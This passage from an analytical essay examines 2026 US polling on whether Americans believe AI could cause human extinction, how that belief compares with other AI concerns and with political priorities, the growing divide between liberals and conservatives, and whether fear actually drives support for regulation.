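The Argument's poll allows a more direct comparison of belief and salience, because the same people answered both questions. Of those respondents, 27% thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The share who thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two was 25%.

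Only about 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked it as a leading political issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the 73% who did not think it likely, between 5% and 6% ranked AI that highly, or about 4% of all voters. These estimates are rough, since rounding means the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. But people who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a leading political issue.

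This looks irrational if respondents meant "likely" in its usual sense, because very little could matter more than the probable death of everyone. But some may have meant only that extinction was possible. Others may expect it so far in the future that inflation or health care seems more urgent, or may think that no politician could prevent it.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change this. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison supports the idea that an issue can quickly become important to voters, but the end of Roe changed the law in ways people could see at once, while a warning about extinction changes nothing they can see.

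Extinction is also only one of many dangers of AI that worry the public. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% of people were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs. All 15 of the other dangers YouGov listed made more people very concerned than extinction did, and the lowest figure among them was 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. A politician who wants to respond to public concern about AI can therefore address many other dangers before extinction.

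### What the September warnings changed

Other warnings soon followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026. By the middle of the month, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, had called for slower development. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would help China.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can distrust these leaders and still believe that their fear is sincere.

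Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after the warnings, in the same words, whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In late March, 55% expected more harm, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. At the end of September, 53% did. The warnings evidently did not make Americans in general think worse of AI's effect on their daily lives.

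That question may have been poorly suited to detecting a change, because a person can believe both that AI makes her own life easier and that it might one day kill everyone. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is a better test. YouGov (2023) first asked it shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, and the firm has repeated it since. The table combines respondents who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. The second result comes from YouGov, and MarketingProfs reported the third.

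| Dates | Sample | Concerned about AI ending the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell for a year and a half before rising again, and YouGov had already noticed an increase during 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was back where it had started, despite three years of statements, books and new AI models. A campaigner could therefore claim either a nine-point surge, by comparing only the last two rows, or no change at all, by comparing the first and last.

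Other repeated questions show opinion turning against AI well before September. In the year before Quinnipiac's March poll, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, according to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024.

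In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The wording made caution attractive, since few people want a company to get something wrong. Still, a pollster could find a large majority for going slowly more than a year before Coxon's warnings.

Some evidence suggests that the warnings had an effect. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But even a clear rise in concern between August and late September could have come from the recent hacking by AI agents instead. Most of the September polls also asked new questions, so they show what Americans thought after the warnings but not how many had changed their minds.

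### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest long-term change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

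The warnings can't have caused all of this, because the comparison covers more than three years. YouGov also interviews different people each time, so part of the 19-point rise could come from people who began or stopped calling themselves liberal, though that could hardly explain all of it.

The division between the parties looked much smaller in YouGov's survey that spring, when 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, so party and ideology divide people differently, and both sets of figures could be right even if nothing changed over the summer. In an earlier survey for the research site Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, but that measure was broader and gave a lot of weight to scams and misinformation.

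Party leaders may be part of the explanation. Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, which gave his supporters a cue to do the same. Liberals who dislike him may have become more worried because he was in charge of AI policy. If this is right, conservative opinion might be flat only because Trump's reassurance offset worrying news. To test this, a pollster could tell a random half of respondents about Trump's position before asking how concerned they are.

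In another YouGov question from September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were "very serious". The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Republicans may be more willing to say that a risk exists than to call it very serious.

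The two groups of voters differed somewhat more on policy, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supporting a pause. Still, 44% is a lot of support for something Trump opposes, and Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Republican sponsors of AI legislation therefore still have voters to appeal to. But if concern about extinction becomes a liberal opinion, a bill justified by extinction risk will start to look liberal, whatever it contains.

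### Whether belief causes support

Liberals also tend to favour regulating companies in general. If liberals now worry more about extinction and want stricter AI laws, the worry may have made them want the laws. Or they may already have wanted the laws and found extinction a convincing new argument for them. Something else, such as distrust of technology companies, may also have caused both.

A common cause, such as distrust of technology companies, could mislead a pollster into thinking that fear of extinction makes voters support a strict law. Suppose that half of 1,000 voters distrust technology companies. Of these, 60% fear extinction, and 80% support the law whether or not they fear extinction. Of the trusting voters, 20% fear extinction and 40% support the law, again regardless of their fear. The pollster would then find that 280 of the 400 voters who fear extinction support the law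 (70%), compared with 320 of the 600 who don't (53%), a gap of 17 points even though fear has no effect on anyone's opinion of the law.

Surveys have found correlations of this kind. Rethink Priorities found that people's views on whether AI would do more good than harm were associated with their support for regulation and for a pause on research. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) noted that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted. Someone who looked only at belief in extinction risk could attribute support to that belief when it came from worries about jobs.

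Differences between the parties are another reason to doubt that belief determines support. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap was much larger than the four-point gap in concern about extinction that YouGov found a few weeks later. The surveys differ in many ways, but if concern about extinction were the main reason for wanting regulation, the parties should have been closer on regulation too.

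Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people again in June and July, so its evidence on how opinions changed is unusually good. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country did not rise. It went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. Local campaigns over electricity bills and noise are a likelier reason for the growing opposition than any change in beliefs about AI.

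Experiments avoid the problem of common causes because participants are randomly assigned to read the warning. The best evidence that fear affects policy views is still Roniger's experiment, in which the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. So belief probably has some effect. But a six-month pause on some AI development is much milder than a lasting ban, and a reader who supported the pause in a survey might still give the cost of living more weight than AI when voting.
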